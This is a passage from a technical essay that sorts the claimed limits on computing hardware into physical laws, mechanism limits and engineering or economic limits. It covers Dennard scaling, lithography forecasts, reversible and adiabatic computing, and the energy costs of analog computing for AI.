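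1. Does it follow from a law of nature without naming a device or a material? The Landauer limit does, because its derivation needs only a bit, a temperature and the second law. The rule that a transistor needs 60 millivolts to cut its current tenfold does not, because its derivation needs a particular kind of switch, which makes it a mechanism limit.
2. Which assumptions does the derivation use, and can a device break them? Even a law has conditions. The speed of light delays a computation only when one part needs a result from another part some distance away.
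3. Has any laboratory device passed it? One genuine exception shows that a limit is not a law, provided that the experimenters counted everything. The memory that erased bits for 78% of the Landauer limit relied on a feedback circuit whose own energy was not part of the figure.
4. Does it bind at today's values? A limit can be perfectly sound and still have no effect on any machine that people know how to build, as with the Bekenstein bound on memory.
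5. Would money or time remove it? If a solution works but costs too much, the limit is economic. If nobody has a working solution and no law rules one out, it is an engineering limit.

Many claimed limits are engineering or economic limits, because they are based only on failed attempts or high prices and are not derived from physical law.

The table applies the questions to the main barriers. It includes transistor size and lithography, which is the printing of circuits with light.

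| Claimed limit | From a law alone? | Assumption a device could break | Has a laboratory device passed it? | Does it bind today? | Would money or time remove it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit erasure (kT ln 2) | Yes | The computation erases bits | No, counting all the energy | No, chips use millions of times more | No | Physical law |
| Thermal errors (63 kT per switch) | No | The circuit turns its stored energy into heat | Only if the energy of the controls is left out | No, chips used about 1,000 kT in 2014 | Not in ordinary CMOS | Mechanism |
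| 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current | No | Electrons climb over an energy barrier | Yes, tunnelling transistors | Yes | Not in ordinary transistors | Mechanism |
| Wire capacitance | No | Bits travel as charge on metal wires | Yes, optical links | Yes | Only partly | Mechanism |
| Memory bandwidth | No | Memory chips have few connections to the processor | Yes, and newer products keep raising it | Yes | Mostly | Engineering and economic |
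| Light-speed delay | Yes | Each step needs a distant result | No | Rarely | No | Physical law |
| Heat removal | No | The coolant stays outside the silicon | Yes, 790 watts per square centimetre in 1981 | Yes | Mostly | Engineering |
| Transistor size (4 to 5 nanometre gate) | No | The transistor is made of silicon | Yes, at 0.34 nanometres | Not yet | Partly | Mechanism |
| Lithography (details much smaller than the wavelength) | No | One exposure prints the whole pattern | Yes, in mass production | Only as a cost | Yes | Mechanism for one exposure, economic for the chip |

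The size limit in the table applies to the gate, the transistor's control terminal. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk cites an estimate that thermal noise would make a transistor switch at random if its gate were shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres, though it notes that the figure depends on the material. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have made a 0.34-nanometre transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulphide, but making one is far easier than making billions on a chip.

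Atoms set a firmer limit, which Markov puts at about one device per nanometre. Chips are further from this limit than the names of their manufacturing processes suggest. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho and colleagues.

Memory bandwidth is partly an economic limit because faster memory is available but costs more. Asterisk reports a price of about $120 per gigabyte for the most advanced high-bandwidth memory, compared with about $3 per gigabyte for ordinary DRAM.

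### When a law binds only one mechanism

The 60-millivolt rule is hard to classify because it combines a law about heat with a description of one kind of switch, in which electrons must climb over a barrier. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons instead pass through the barrier, which quantum mechanics allows when the barrier is thin, and the gate controls how easily they do so. Experimental versions have switched more sharply than 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, but they have generally carried too little current for fast chips. The rule is therefore a sound basis for predicting the next few generations of CMOS, but not for predicting all future computers.

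Electromagnetism fixes the capacitance (the charge held per volt) of a wire of a given shape, but no physical law requires bits to travel as charge on a wire.

The speed of light presents the opposite problem, because it is an absolute limit but usually isn't the cause of delay. When GPUs in a server combine their results, most of the time goes to software, switches and waiting.

### Markov's classification

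Markov arranges the known limits in a grid. The rows are the five levels of the machine, from fundamental physics up to whole systems with their software. The columns show what each limit affects: manufacturing, design and testing, energy and time, space and time, or information and complexity.

The fundamental row lists the Landauer limit under energy and time, and the speed of light under space and time. Leakage is in the device row, and cooling efficiency is in the circuit row. The fundamental row also includes Amdahl's law, which is arithmetic, not physics. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole program more than ten times faster.

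Markov's distinction between loose and tight limits is more useful than the grid for judging forecasts. A loose limit is so far from current practice that designers can ignore it, while a tight one is close to what machines achieve. He finds that most limits derived from first principles are very loose and that reasonably tight limits are rare. He also finds that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology.

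His main example of a tight limit is Fisher's 1988 result on parallel computing. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. The number of processors within that distance grows as t² on a flat chip and t³ in a solid block. Each processor can do at most t steps of work, so the total work is at most proportional to t³ on the chip and t⁴ in the block. Ignoring constant factors, a job that would take one processor a trillion steps therefore takes at least 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 in a solid one, however many processors the machine has. Stacking chips helps, but by much less than the number of added processors would suggest.

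Markov also warns that trouble with a new technology may be a sign of an undiscovered physical law. He suggests that the difficulty of building large, reliable quantum computers could be an example. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a barrier is temporary just because no known law explains it.

### Why Dennard scaling ended

For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made chips faster without, in principle, making them hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) divided a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. They built a pair with κ = 5, and the smaller transistor's electrical measurements, once rescaled, closely matched the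 larger one's.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains why the power per unit area stays constant. After one round of shrinking, κ² times as many gates fit in the same area and each switches κ times as often. Shorter wires reduce the capacitance per gate to 1/κ of what it was. The voltage also falls to 1/κ, and energy depends on its square. Multiplying the four effects gives

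κ² × κ × 1/κ × 1/κ² = 1

With κ = 1.4, a typical value for one generation, a chip gets twice as many gates running 1.4 times as fast for the same power. The energy per switching event falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7.

The 1974 paper had already identified the weakness. The voltage needed to shut off the current depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so this part of its behaviour "does not scale as desired". At first this hardly mattered, because commercial transistors turned on at about 2 volts. By the 130-nanometre generation they turned on at about 0.35 volts, according to *Leakage Current* (Kim, Austin and colleagues, 2003). Another generation of shrinking would have lowered that to 0.25 volts, and by the paper's figures each reduction of 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage by about ten.

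*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation. If voltage stops falling, the 1/κ² factor disappears from the calculation and power per unit area doubles with each generation. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) projected a fourfold rise over two generations. Intel had already cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling.

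Shrinking transistors at a constant voltage still saved energy, but each generation cut the energy per switching event by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.7. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that computing efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

Chipmakers reached a second limit at about the same time. A thin insulator separates the gate from the rest of the transistor, and electrons tunnel through it if it is too thin. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives about seven atoms as the thickness at which leakage becomes serious. In 2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote that manufacturers could not make the insulator any thinner unless a new material succeeded. In 2007 the industry adopted one, hafnium oxide. It transmits the gate's electric influence better than silicon dioxide, so a thicker layer gives the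 gate the same control and leaks less.

The insulator limit depended on the use of silicon dioxide, so it stopped applying when manufacturers replaced that material. The voltage limit still holds, and it depends only on thermal electrons and a barrier. From the mid-1990s to the 130-nanometre generation, supply voltage was about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size. Continuing that trend would have brought it to 0.45 volts at 45 nanometres, but chips still use about 0.7 volts.

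### The forecast that leakage would take over

Leakage made up less than 2% of a processor's energy use in a 2014 study cited by Ho and colleagues, although many engineers in the early 2000s had expected it to become the largest use of power in a chip. Butts and Sohi predicted in *A Static Power Model for Architects* that it would reach half of total power within three generations. Kim and colleagues used an industry roadmap to project that it would exceed the power used for switching once features shrank below 65 nanometres. The trend seemed to support these predictions, since leakage had grown from about 0.01% of switching power in 1-micrometre chips to about 10% at 100 nanometres, according to Ho and colleagues.

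Part of the explanation is that designers choose how much their transistors leak. Kim and colleagues calculated that raising the turn-on voltage by 0.1 volts cuts leakage about tenfold and slows switching by only about 15%. Horowitz and colleagues argued that a chip uses the least total power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the active power. By that reasoning, designers deliberately let leakage increase and had no reason to let it go far beyond that point. They stopped the increase by no longer lowering the voltage, which ended Dennard scaling.

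The remaining improvement came from better transistors. Hafnium oxide reduced leakage through the gate, as Kim and colleagues had thought a new insulator might do by 2010. FinFETs, whose gates wrap around the channel, then reduced the current through switched-off transistors by orders of magnitude.

The FinFET obeys the 60-millivolt rule. The rule's minimum rises with temperature, to 74 millivolts at 100 °C, but Dennard, Cai and Kumar give about 100 millivolts for hot chips in 2006. At a turn-on voltage of 0.35 volts, going from 100 millivolts to the minimum would by itself reduce leakage about 17-fold. The forecasters had assumed that all small transistors would leak like flat ones.

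### The predicted end of lithography

Experts have been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, as Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, recounts. They relied on a standard formula for the smallest feature that a lens can project:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and k depends on the lens and the light-sensitive coating. The experts assumed a k of 1, a largest practical NA of 0.167 and a shortest usable wavelength of 240 nanometres. With these values, the formula gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

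The formula was sound, but the numbers used in it reflected the equipment and practices of the 1970s. The limit on NA came partly from chipmakers' requirement that the image stay sharp over a depth three times the size of the smallest feature. Wider lenses have a shallower focus, so this requirement ruled out any NA above about 0.17. Better manufacturing later let chipmakers accept a shallower focus and use wider lenses. By about 1990, NA had passed 0.4, while k had fallen to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

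When Henderson wrote, experts had moved their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres. A year later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that some people, himself included, had said the same about 1 micrometre. Flagello, a researcher at Nikon, has since reported mass production of features one-twentieth as wide as the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres for 193-nanometre light.

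Diffraction still limits how closely lines can be packed in one exposure. With 193-nanometre light and the widest lenses, the spacing from one line to the next is at least about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers get around this by printing two patterns separately, with the lines of one falling between the lines of the other. Each exposure is still subject to the diffraction limit, but the method costs about twice as much, according to SPIE's *Fab Future*. Moore had expected money to become the main constraint, since the price of a production tool had risen from about $12,000 in 1968 to a projected $12 million.

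Henderson points out that the early predictions could easily have looked correct. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If X-rays had replaced light on schedule, the formula would have seemed to explain why. A predicted limit can appear to come true because investors believe it and put their money elsewhere.

The limits that engineers overcame had all been derived partly from a fact about the practice of the time, such as the width of a lens, the material of an insulator or the shape of a transistor. The 60-millivolt rule and the spacing limit for a single exposure have held because they depend on physics and on a mechanism that manufacturers still use. A few cases from one well-funded industry can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that the numbers in a derivation are worth checking before the law behind it.

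### Two opposite mistakes

Treating an engineering barrier as a physical law makes the end of progress look closer than it is. Manufacturers were already mass-producing chips with features much smaller than the wavelength of light when the Asterisk article called that wavelength a physical limit on transistor size and claimed that they "simply can't" etch features much smaller than it.

The article also treats a trend as a limit. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, and the article calculated that if this trend continued and memory remained the bottleneck, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030. It acknowledged that memory might improve faster. NVIDIA's Rubin already has 6.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, although it is a larger chip.

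The opposite mistake is to treat a large gap between current hardware and a physical limit as proof that engineers can close it. Markov recounts that an industry roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, which ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. No physical law forbids a 10-gigahertz clock, and the quantum speed limit for a switch with enough energy to be reliable is more than 100,000 times higher. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising long before they came near that limit. Markov blames such forecasts on people assuming solutions that nobody had developed yet.

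He gives a similar contrast for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Estimates based on ultimate physical limits projected that it would last another 150 or even 600 years, while the industry's roadmap projected 10 to 20.

Current AI chips use several million times the Landauer minimum for a machine that erases ten bits per operation, so that limit will not stop the next improvement. But the estimated ceiling for CMOS is only a few hundred times today's efficiency, so the gap to the Landauer limit doesn't show how much CMOS can improve. Anyone who claims that hardware can go far beyond the CMOS ceiling needs to name a mechanism that the ceiling does not cover. Stronger evidence would be a fast, reliable device that uses the mechanism and still saves energy even with its controls, power supply and cooling included.

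## Ask whether reversible computing removes the minimum

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computation that erases nothing has no such minimum. Reversible computing tries to avoid erasure by building every calculation from steps that the machine can undo. This removes the minimum for the intermediate steps, but a computer that reuses its memory must still erase old inputs and results at some point. The more immediate benefit is that a reversible circuit can return most of the energy stored in its wires and transistors to the power supply, and that energy is hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

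### Compute, copy, undo

Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* recounts that Landauer considered a machine that never deleted anything. He gave up on the idea because the machine would have to record every step, and the records would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns the memory that held the intermediate results to blank and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

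A small example is checking whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. An ordinary AND gate loses information, so it cannot run backwards. A Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly because it leaves two input bits unchanged and flips a third bit only if both inputs are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the inputs, and using the gate again returns it to 0. The table shows how two scratch bits, s and t, and an answer bit, r, change when a, b and c are all 1.

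| Step | s | t | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip s if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip t if s and c are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy: flip r if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo: flip t if s and c are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undo: flip s if a and b are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two steps return t and s to 0 without erasing information, because the bits still in memory determine whether a flip is needed. The same five steps work for all eight combinations of inputs. Two ordinary AND gates would need only two steps, but if they discarded random inputs, they would lose about 2.5 bits and release at least 7 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

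Undoing a calculation takes about as long as doing it, so Bennett's method roughly doubles the running time. Memory is the bigger problem, because a million-step calculation needs space for a million records. According to Quanta Magazine, Bennett published a better compromise between time and memory in 1989.

One such compromise uses checkpoints. Suppose the computer divides its million steps into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. After each block it saves a copy of its working state, then undoes the block to clear the records. At the end it clears the saved copies by rerunning each block from the copy before it. This takes four million steps, but the computer never holds more than 1,000 saved copies and 1,000 records. It could keep only about 20 saved copies by repeatedly splitting the calculation in half, running both halves and then undoing the first. Each split replaces two half-length runs with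 three, so 20 rounds of splitting make the calculation about 3,300 times as long.

AI needs less of this machinery than most software does because adding products to an exact running total is already reversible. Only the intermediate results inside each multiplier need clearing, and Bennett's method can clear them before the next multiplication starts.

### Charging slowly

A circuit that erased nothing could still waste nearly all its energy. To charge a wire or transistor with capacitance C to a voltage V, a conventional power supply delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored, and the other half, ½CV², turns into heat in the transistor that carries the current. A transistor with less resistance doesn't reduce this heat, because the current rises to compensate. When the circuit drains the charge to ground, the stored half turns into heat as well.

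Adiabatic charging avoids most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor always stays small. Moving a charge CV in a time t takes a current of CV/t. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. Doubling the charging time halves the loss. Lowering the supply voltage just as gradually lets the charge flow back into the supply for reuse in the next cycle.

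The charge can return only if a transistor connects it to the supply while the two are at the same voltage. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* says that a transistor in such a circuit must never be turned on while there is a voltage across it, or turned off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule causes large losses. To follow them, the circuit needs another signal that still determines the stored bit, so that the right transistor turns on at the right moment. If the circuit has lost that information, it has to drain the charge suddenly.

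Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, concludes from this that an adiabatic circuit loses the full CV² when it erases a bit, rather than just kT ln 2. For a small switch in a 45-nanometre process, Thornton puts CV² at 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 720,000 times the Landauer limit. In a 28-nanometre process, it is still about 230,000 times the limit. Avoiding erasure therefore saves energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit. Even occasional erasures limit the savings. If one charging cycle in a hundred ends with an erasure, the circuit can reduce its energy loss by at most a factor of a hundred.

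### Speed against energy

Thornton's switch has a capacitance of 1.7 femtofarads and runs at 1.1 volts, so charging it suddenly wastes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If its resistance is 10,000 ohms, a plausible value for a small transistor, RC is 17 picoseconds.

| Charging time | Heat from gradual charging (joules) | Saving compared with sudden charging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 29-fold |
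| 10 nanoseconds | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 290-fold |
| 100 nanoseconds | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2,900-fold |

A full cycle also includes time for holding the value and recovering the charge, so a charging time of 1 nanosecond allows a clock of perhaps 250 megahertz, about a seventh of the H100's.

Leakage limits how much energy slower charging can save. Thornton gives the energy of a real adiabatic circuit as the sum of the gradual-charging loss, a fixed loss that some circuit designs cannot avoid, and the leakage power multiplied by the time. Slowing the circuit reduces the first term but increases the last, so an intermediate speed uses the least energy. If the switch above leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some older transistors did, the best charging time would be about 1.8 nanoseconds and the saving only 26-fold. With the leakage of 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes measured in a FinFET, the best time would be about 400 nanoseconds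 and the saving almost 6,000-fold. These calculations combine values from different generations of transistor and leave out the fixed loss, so they only illustrate how strongly the saving depends on leakage.

In the FinFET case, each charging would release about 42 kT, less than the 63 kT that a conventional switch needs to be reliable. The circuit would be no less reliable, because it would still store its bits with the full voltage.

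If work can run in parallel, adding chips makes up for the lower speed. Suppose a company replaces one adiabatic chip with ten, each running at a tenth of the speed. The total output stays the same, but each operation loses a tenth as much energy, so the ten chips together use a tenth as much power as the original. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the exact relationship between heat and speed for reversible computers in 2022. Quanta Magazine describes AI as the most promising application for these computers because AI calculations already run on many processors in parallel. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

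The argument is weaker for some AI work. When an H100 generates text for a single user, its multipliers are idle so much of the time that they could run a hundred times slower without delaying the text. But reading the weights from memory takes over 50 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save less than 2%. If 300 users share each reading of the weights, the arithmetic takes about five times as much energy as the reading, and reducing it becomes well worthwhile. But the multipliers are then busy all the time, so slowing them down means buying more chips.

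### What the test chips have shown

JASON, a group that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic in 1984 as a way to save energy in chips. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have since made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip large enough to sell.

Michael Frank has worked on the idea for most of that time. In 1995 he joined a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that built some of the early prototypes, and he later led research at Sandia National Laboratories. His team there developed S2LAL, a type of circuit that in principle avoids every sudden discharge (*Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, 2020). But it needs eight clock signals and, by Thornton's account, roughly twice as many devices per stage as 2LAL,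 Frank's simpler design. Sandia also designed and made a test chip, according to Sandia News, but the 2LAL results in its article *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* come from simulations.

Simulations have usually predicted larger energy savings than measurements have shown. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated a ten-fold reduction in switching energy for lightly modified CMOS gates in a 32-nanometre process. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) gives a similar factor from simulations of an older process, but a factor of only about five from measurements by Amirante and colleagues on a different design.

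Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley founded in 2021 with the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini. The company's first test chip, Ice River, contains reversible logic and a resonator, a circuit that stores the energy the logic returns and supplies it again in the next cycle. Frank says it is the first chip to combine the two.

Before the Ice River chip arrived, Vaire's simulations predicted that it would recycle 50% of its energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May 2025, Fortune reported that initial tests suggested a similar saving, though nobody had independently verified it (Kahn, 2025). In the August 2025 test, Ice River used only about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

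Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells a report in EE Times, gives a speed of 500 megahertz, a 22-nanometre process, and "recovery factors" of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adding circuit. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy the logic handles in each cycle divided by the energy it loses. A factor of 1.77 therefore means that the chip recovered 44% of the energy, and 1.41 means 29%, which agrees with Science News. The Quantum Zeitgeist article is not fully reliable, since it dates the announcement to March 2025 and is inconsistent about whether the chip beat the simulations.

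The recovery factor seems to include the resonator's own losses, because Quantum Zeitgeist describes comparing the power lost in the resonator with the power lost by an ordinary driver producing a square wave. This tests the resonator fairly, but it doesn't show that a reversible adder uses less energy than the best conventional one. If the reversible adder had twice the capacitance of a conventional adder, it would still use about 40% more energy with a recovery factor of 1.41. Earley told Clarke the team had deliberately kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized", and that the second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area.

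As of late September 2026, Vaire's list of articles included no measurements from that second chip. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. That would be about 20 times the estimated ceiling for conventional CMOS, but Ice River's adder has so far demonstrated a factor of 1.41.

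### The objections and the replies

DeBenedictis thinks the field has been repeating itself. Each project meets the same objections, such as leakage, extra area and poor design tools, and each new funder accepts them as risks and pays for another small chip. He argues that the real obstacle is the resonator, because the coil that stores the returned energy (the inductor) loses too much of it.

He tests this with a hypothetical one-square-centimetre chip that uses 100 watts at 1 gigahertz, which is close to the H100's heat density. He calculates that copper inductors covering the chip would limit the saving to about 6-fold with zigzag wires or 13-fold with spirals, even if nothing else in the chip lost energy. A 4,000-fold saving would need inductors hundreds of times better.

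DeBenedictis proposes using superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of electrons instead of a magnetic field. In his simulation, a chip with these inductors recycles 29/30 of its energy. But the inductors work only when cold, and he estimates that a chip like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them. He thinks a more realistic first use is in the control circuits of quantum computers, which already have to be cold. DeBenedictis is arguing for his own invention, and other types of resonator exist, so his figures don't rule out a room-temperature solution, but they do show why savings calculated for the logic alone can be misleading.

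Extra area is a more serious objection. Most adiabatic circuits carry each signal on a pair of wires, one with the value and one with its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of devices. Vaire expects only "slightly more silicon area" and a lower top speed. The lower speed also matters, because replacing one fast chip with ten slow ones takes ten times the silicon before counting any overhead. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 700-watt chip for a year costs about $600, far less than the chip itself, so at such prices few buyers would buy that much more silicon to save electricity.

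Thornton points out another, less discussed problem. Adiabatic circuits charge every node, or connection point, in every cycle, even if its value hasn't changed. A conventional circuit uses switching energy only when a value changes, so if a tenth of its nodes change in each cycle, it loses an average of 0.05CV² per node. An adiabatic circuit with the same capacitance would lose CV² per node if it recovered nothing, so it must recover more than 95% of that energy to save anything. For a busy multiplier, the break-even point falls to 75% because random data changes half the nodes in each cycle, but that is still well above the 29% that Ice River's adder recovered.

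Another objection is the lack of design tools, and it is the one where recent progress is clearest. Engineers have designed most adiabatic circuits by hand, but Thornton's open-source program RENESIS converts an ordinary circuit design into an adiabatic one and tries to minimize its energy use. On 19 test circuits not used in developing the program, RENESIS's optional optimization steps improved 15, and the median circuit used 9% less energy than the program's standard output. These estimates leave out the energy needed to generate the clock signals. They compare one adiabatic design with another, so they don't measure the saving over conventional CMOS.

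Finally, a reversible computer must still overwrite its memory. This is a small problem for large matrix multiplications, because a computer that keeps its inputs until the end may erase only one bit for every 256 FLOPs. Even if each erasure used the 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of a 45-nanometre switch, erasure alone would allow about 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, hundreds of times the ceiling for conventional chips. But this works only if the running totals are exact. If rounding discarded ten bits per operation, erasure alone would limit the machine to about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is below that ceiling and only 35 times the H100's efficiency.

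### Which obstacles are laws

| Obstacle | What could reduce it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least kT ln 2 per erased bit | Erasing fewer bits | Physical law |
| CV² per erased bit in an adiabatic circuit | Smaller capacitance, lower voltage or fewer erasures | Mechanism |
| Heat that rises with speed, (RC/t)CV² | Slower charging or less resistance | Mechanism |
| Leakage | Transistors that turn off more completely | Mechanism |
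| Resonator losses | Better inductors or another kind of resonator | Engineering |
| Charging nodes that have not changed | Different circuit designs | Engineering |
| More silicon for the same output | Cheaper chips or dearer electricity | Economic |
| Design by hand | Software that optimizes for energy | Engineering |

Norton thinks every molecular process must create entropy, whether or not it erases information, so he would add another physical law to the table. If he is right, making the steps reversible would not remove the minimum, though a clock that drives billions of gates together might create that entropy once per tick instead of once per gate. His dispute with Myrvold does not matter for Ice River or its likely successors, because they still lose far more energy than either philosopher's minimum.

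## Check what analog, optical, thermodynamic and superconducting hardware would change

Analog hardware represents each number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage, rather than by bits as reversible circuits do, and uses the device's physics to multiply. Many optical and thermodynamic computers use variants of this idea based on light or thermal noise. Superconducting computers usually still use bits but carry signals without electrical resistance. Each of the four approaches avoids some limit on CMOS, but published efficiency figures often cover only the part of the machine that improved.

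### Analog arithmetic

A common analog design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores one weight as its conductance, the current it passes per volt. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid does a million multiplications at once without fetching any weights. Engineers call this compute-in-memory. It avoids the step that uses the most energy when an H100 generates text for a single user, which is reading the weights.

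Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the minimum energy physically required to run a deep neural network. Such a network alternates between linear steps, which multiply matrices, and non-linear steps, which apply a simple rule to each resulting value, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for the linear steps, because a signal can in principle pass through a suitable material without losing energy, as light does when it scatters in clear glass.

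The non-linear step does have a minimum in what Tkachenko calls dynamic machines, where signals run through the layers in one direction and switch neurons on or off. The machine resets its neurons before the next input, which erases information. With ν neurons that each switch on with probability p, the minimum is

E ≥ −kTν [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

This energy is the Landauer limit per neuron if half the neurons switch on, and 0.33 kT per neuron if a tenth do. The total depends on the number of neurons, which in a language model is thousands of times smaller than the number of weights.

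A quasi-static machine has no lower limit on the energy it dissipates. It works like a web of springs that settles into its state of lowest energy, and that state is the answer. If the inputs change slowly enough, the machine stays in equilibrium and creates no entropy. It has only one stable state for each input, so it stores no bits to erase later. Norton would presumably dispute that dissipation can reach zero, as he would for a reversible computer.

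Training is different because thermal noise also disturbs the weights. Training examples already give noisy estimates of how each weight should change, and a little extra noise does no harm. To keep thermal noise below the noise from the examples, the machine must drive its weights hard enough to dissipate about 2kT per weight per example. For N weights and D examples (tokens, in a language model), the minimum training energy is about 2NDkT. The table gives Tkachenko's comparison in joules per token.

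| Task | Current hardware | Digital, erasing 16 bits per FLOP | Analog minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Llama 65B | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ (dynamic), 0 (quasi-static) |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ (quasi-static) |

The digital column looks somewhat too high. Tkachenko puts the minimum at 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP. Running Llama 65B takes about 130 billion FLOPs per token, so its minimum is 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token. The same method gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ joules per token for training DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The minimum for analog training would then be only half the minimum for digital training. A digital machine that kept its inputs could go below these digital minimums.

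Arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the 4 joules in the first column. At the H100's rated efficiency, 130 billion FLOPs would take 0.09 joules. An analog multiplier that still had to fetch its weights and wait for other parts of the machine would therefore save little energy.

### The price of precision

Tkachenko's zero applies to an infinitely slow machine. A faster one loses part of the energy it stores, and the amount it must store depends on precision. In the model, each neuron behaves like a spring of stiffness κ, and thermal motion makes its value fluctuate with variance kT/κ. To represent an n-bit number, the full range has to be about 2ⁿ times the typical fluctuation. The energy in the spring at full range, ½κx², is then

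E ≈ ½ × 4ⁿ × kT

This comes to 128 kT at 4 bits, 33,000 kT at 8 bits and 2 billion kT at 16 bits. The standard is lenient, because noise would still often turn one level into its neighbour. At 8 bits the energy is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 2,600 times less than the H100 uses for an 8-bit FLOP. At 16 bits it is 9 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 60 times what Ho and colleagues give for a digital 16-bit operation. Going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies the analog energy by 65,000, but it multiplies the energy of a digital multiplier by only four, according to the square rule. Thermal noise is therefore a mechanism limit that confines efficient analog arithmetic to low precision. This is less of a drawback than it used to be, because AI is moving towards 4-bit formats.

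Converting between analog and digital signals is the other main use of energy, because memory and the rest of the computer are digital. A grid with n rows and n columns needs 2n conversions for n² multiplications, so larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication. Suppose each conversion takes 1 picojoule, a plausible figure at 8 bits. The converters then use 0.02 picojoules per multiplication in a 100-by-100 grid and 0.002 in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-and-add. Even if the grid itself used no energy, the saving could not exceed about 35-fold for the smaller grid or 350-fold for the larger one.

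A larger grid also loses more information at its output. The exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers needs 26 bits, and an 8-bit converter only approximates it. A more precise converter would use much more energy, for the same reason that a more precise analog value does.

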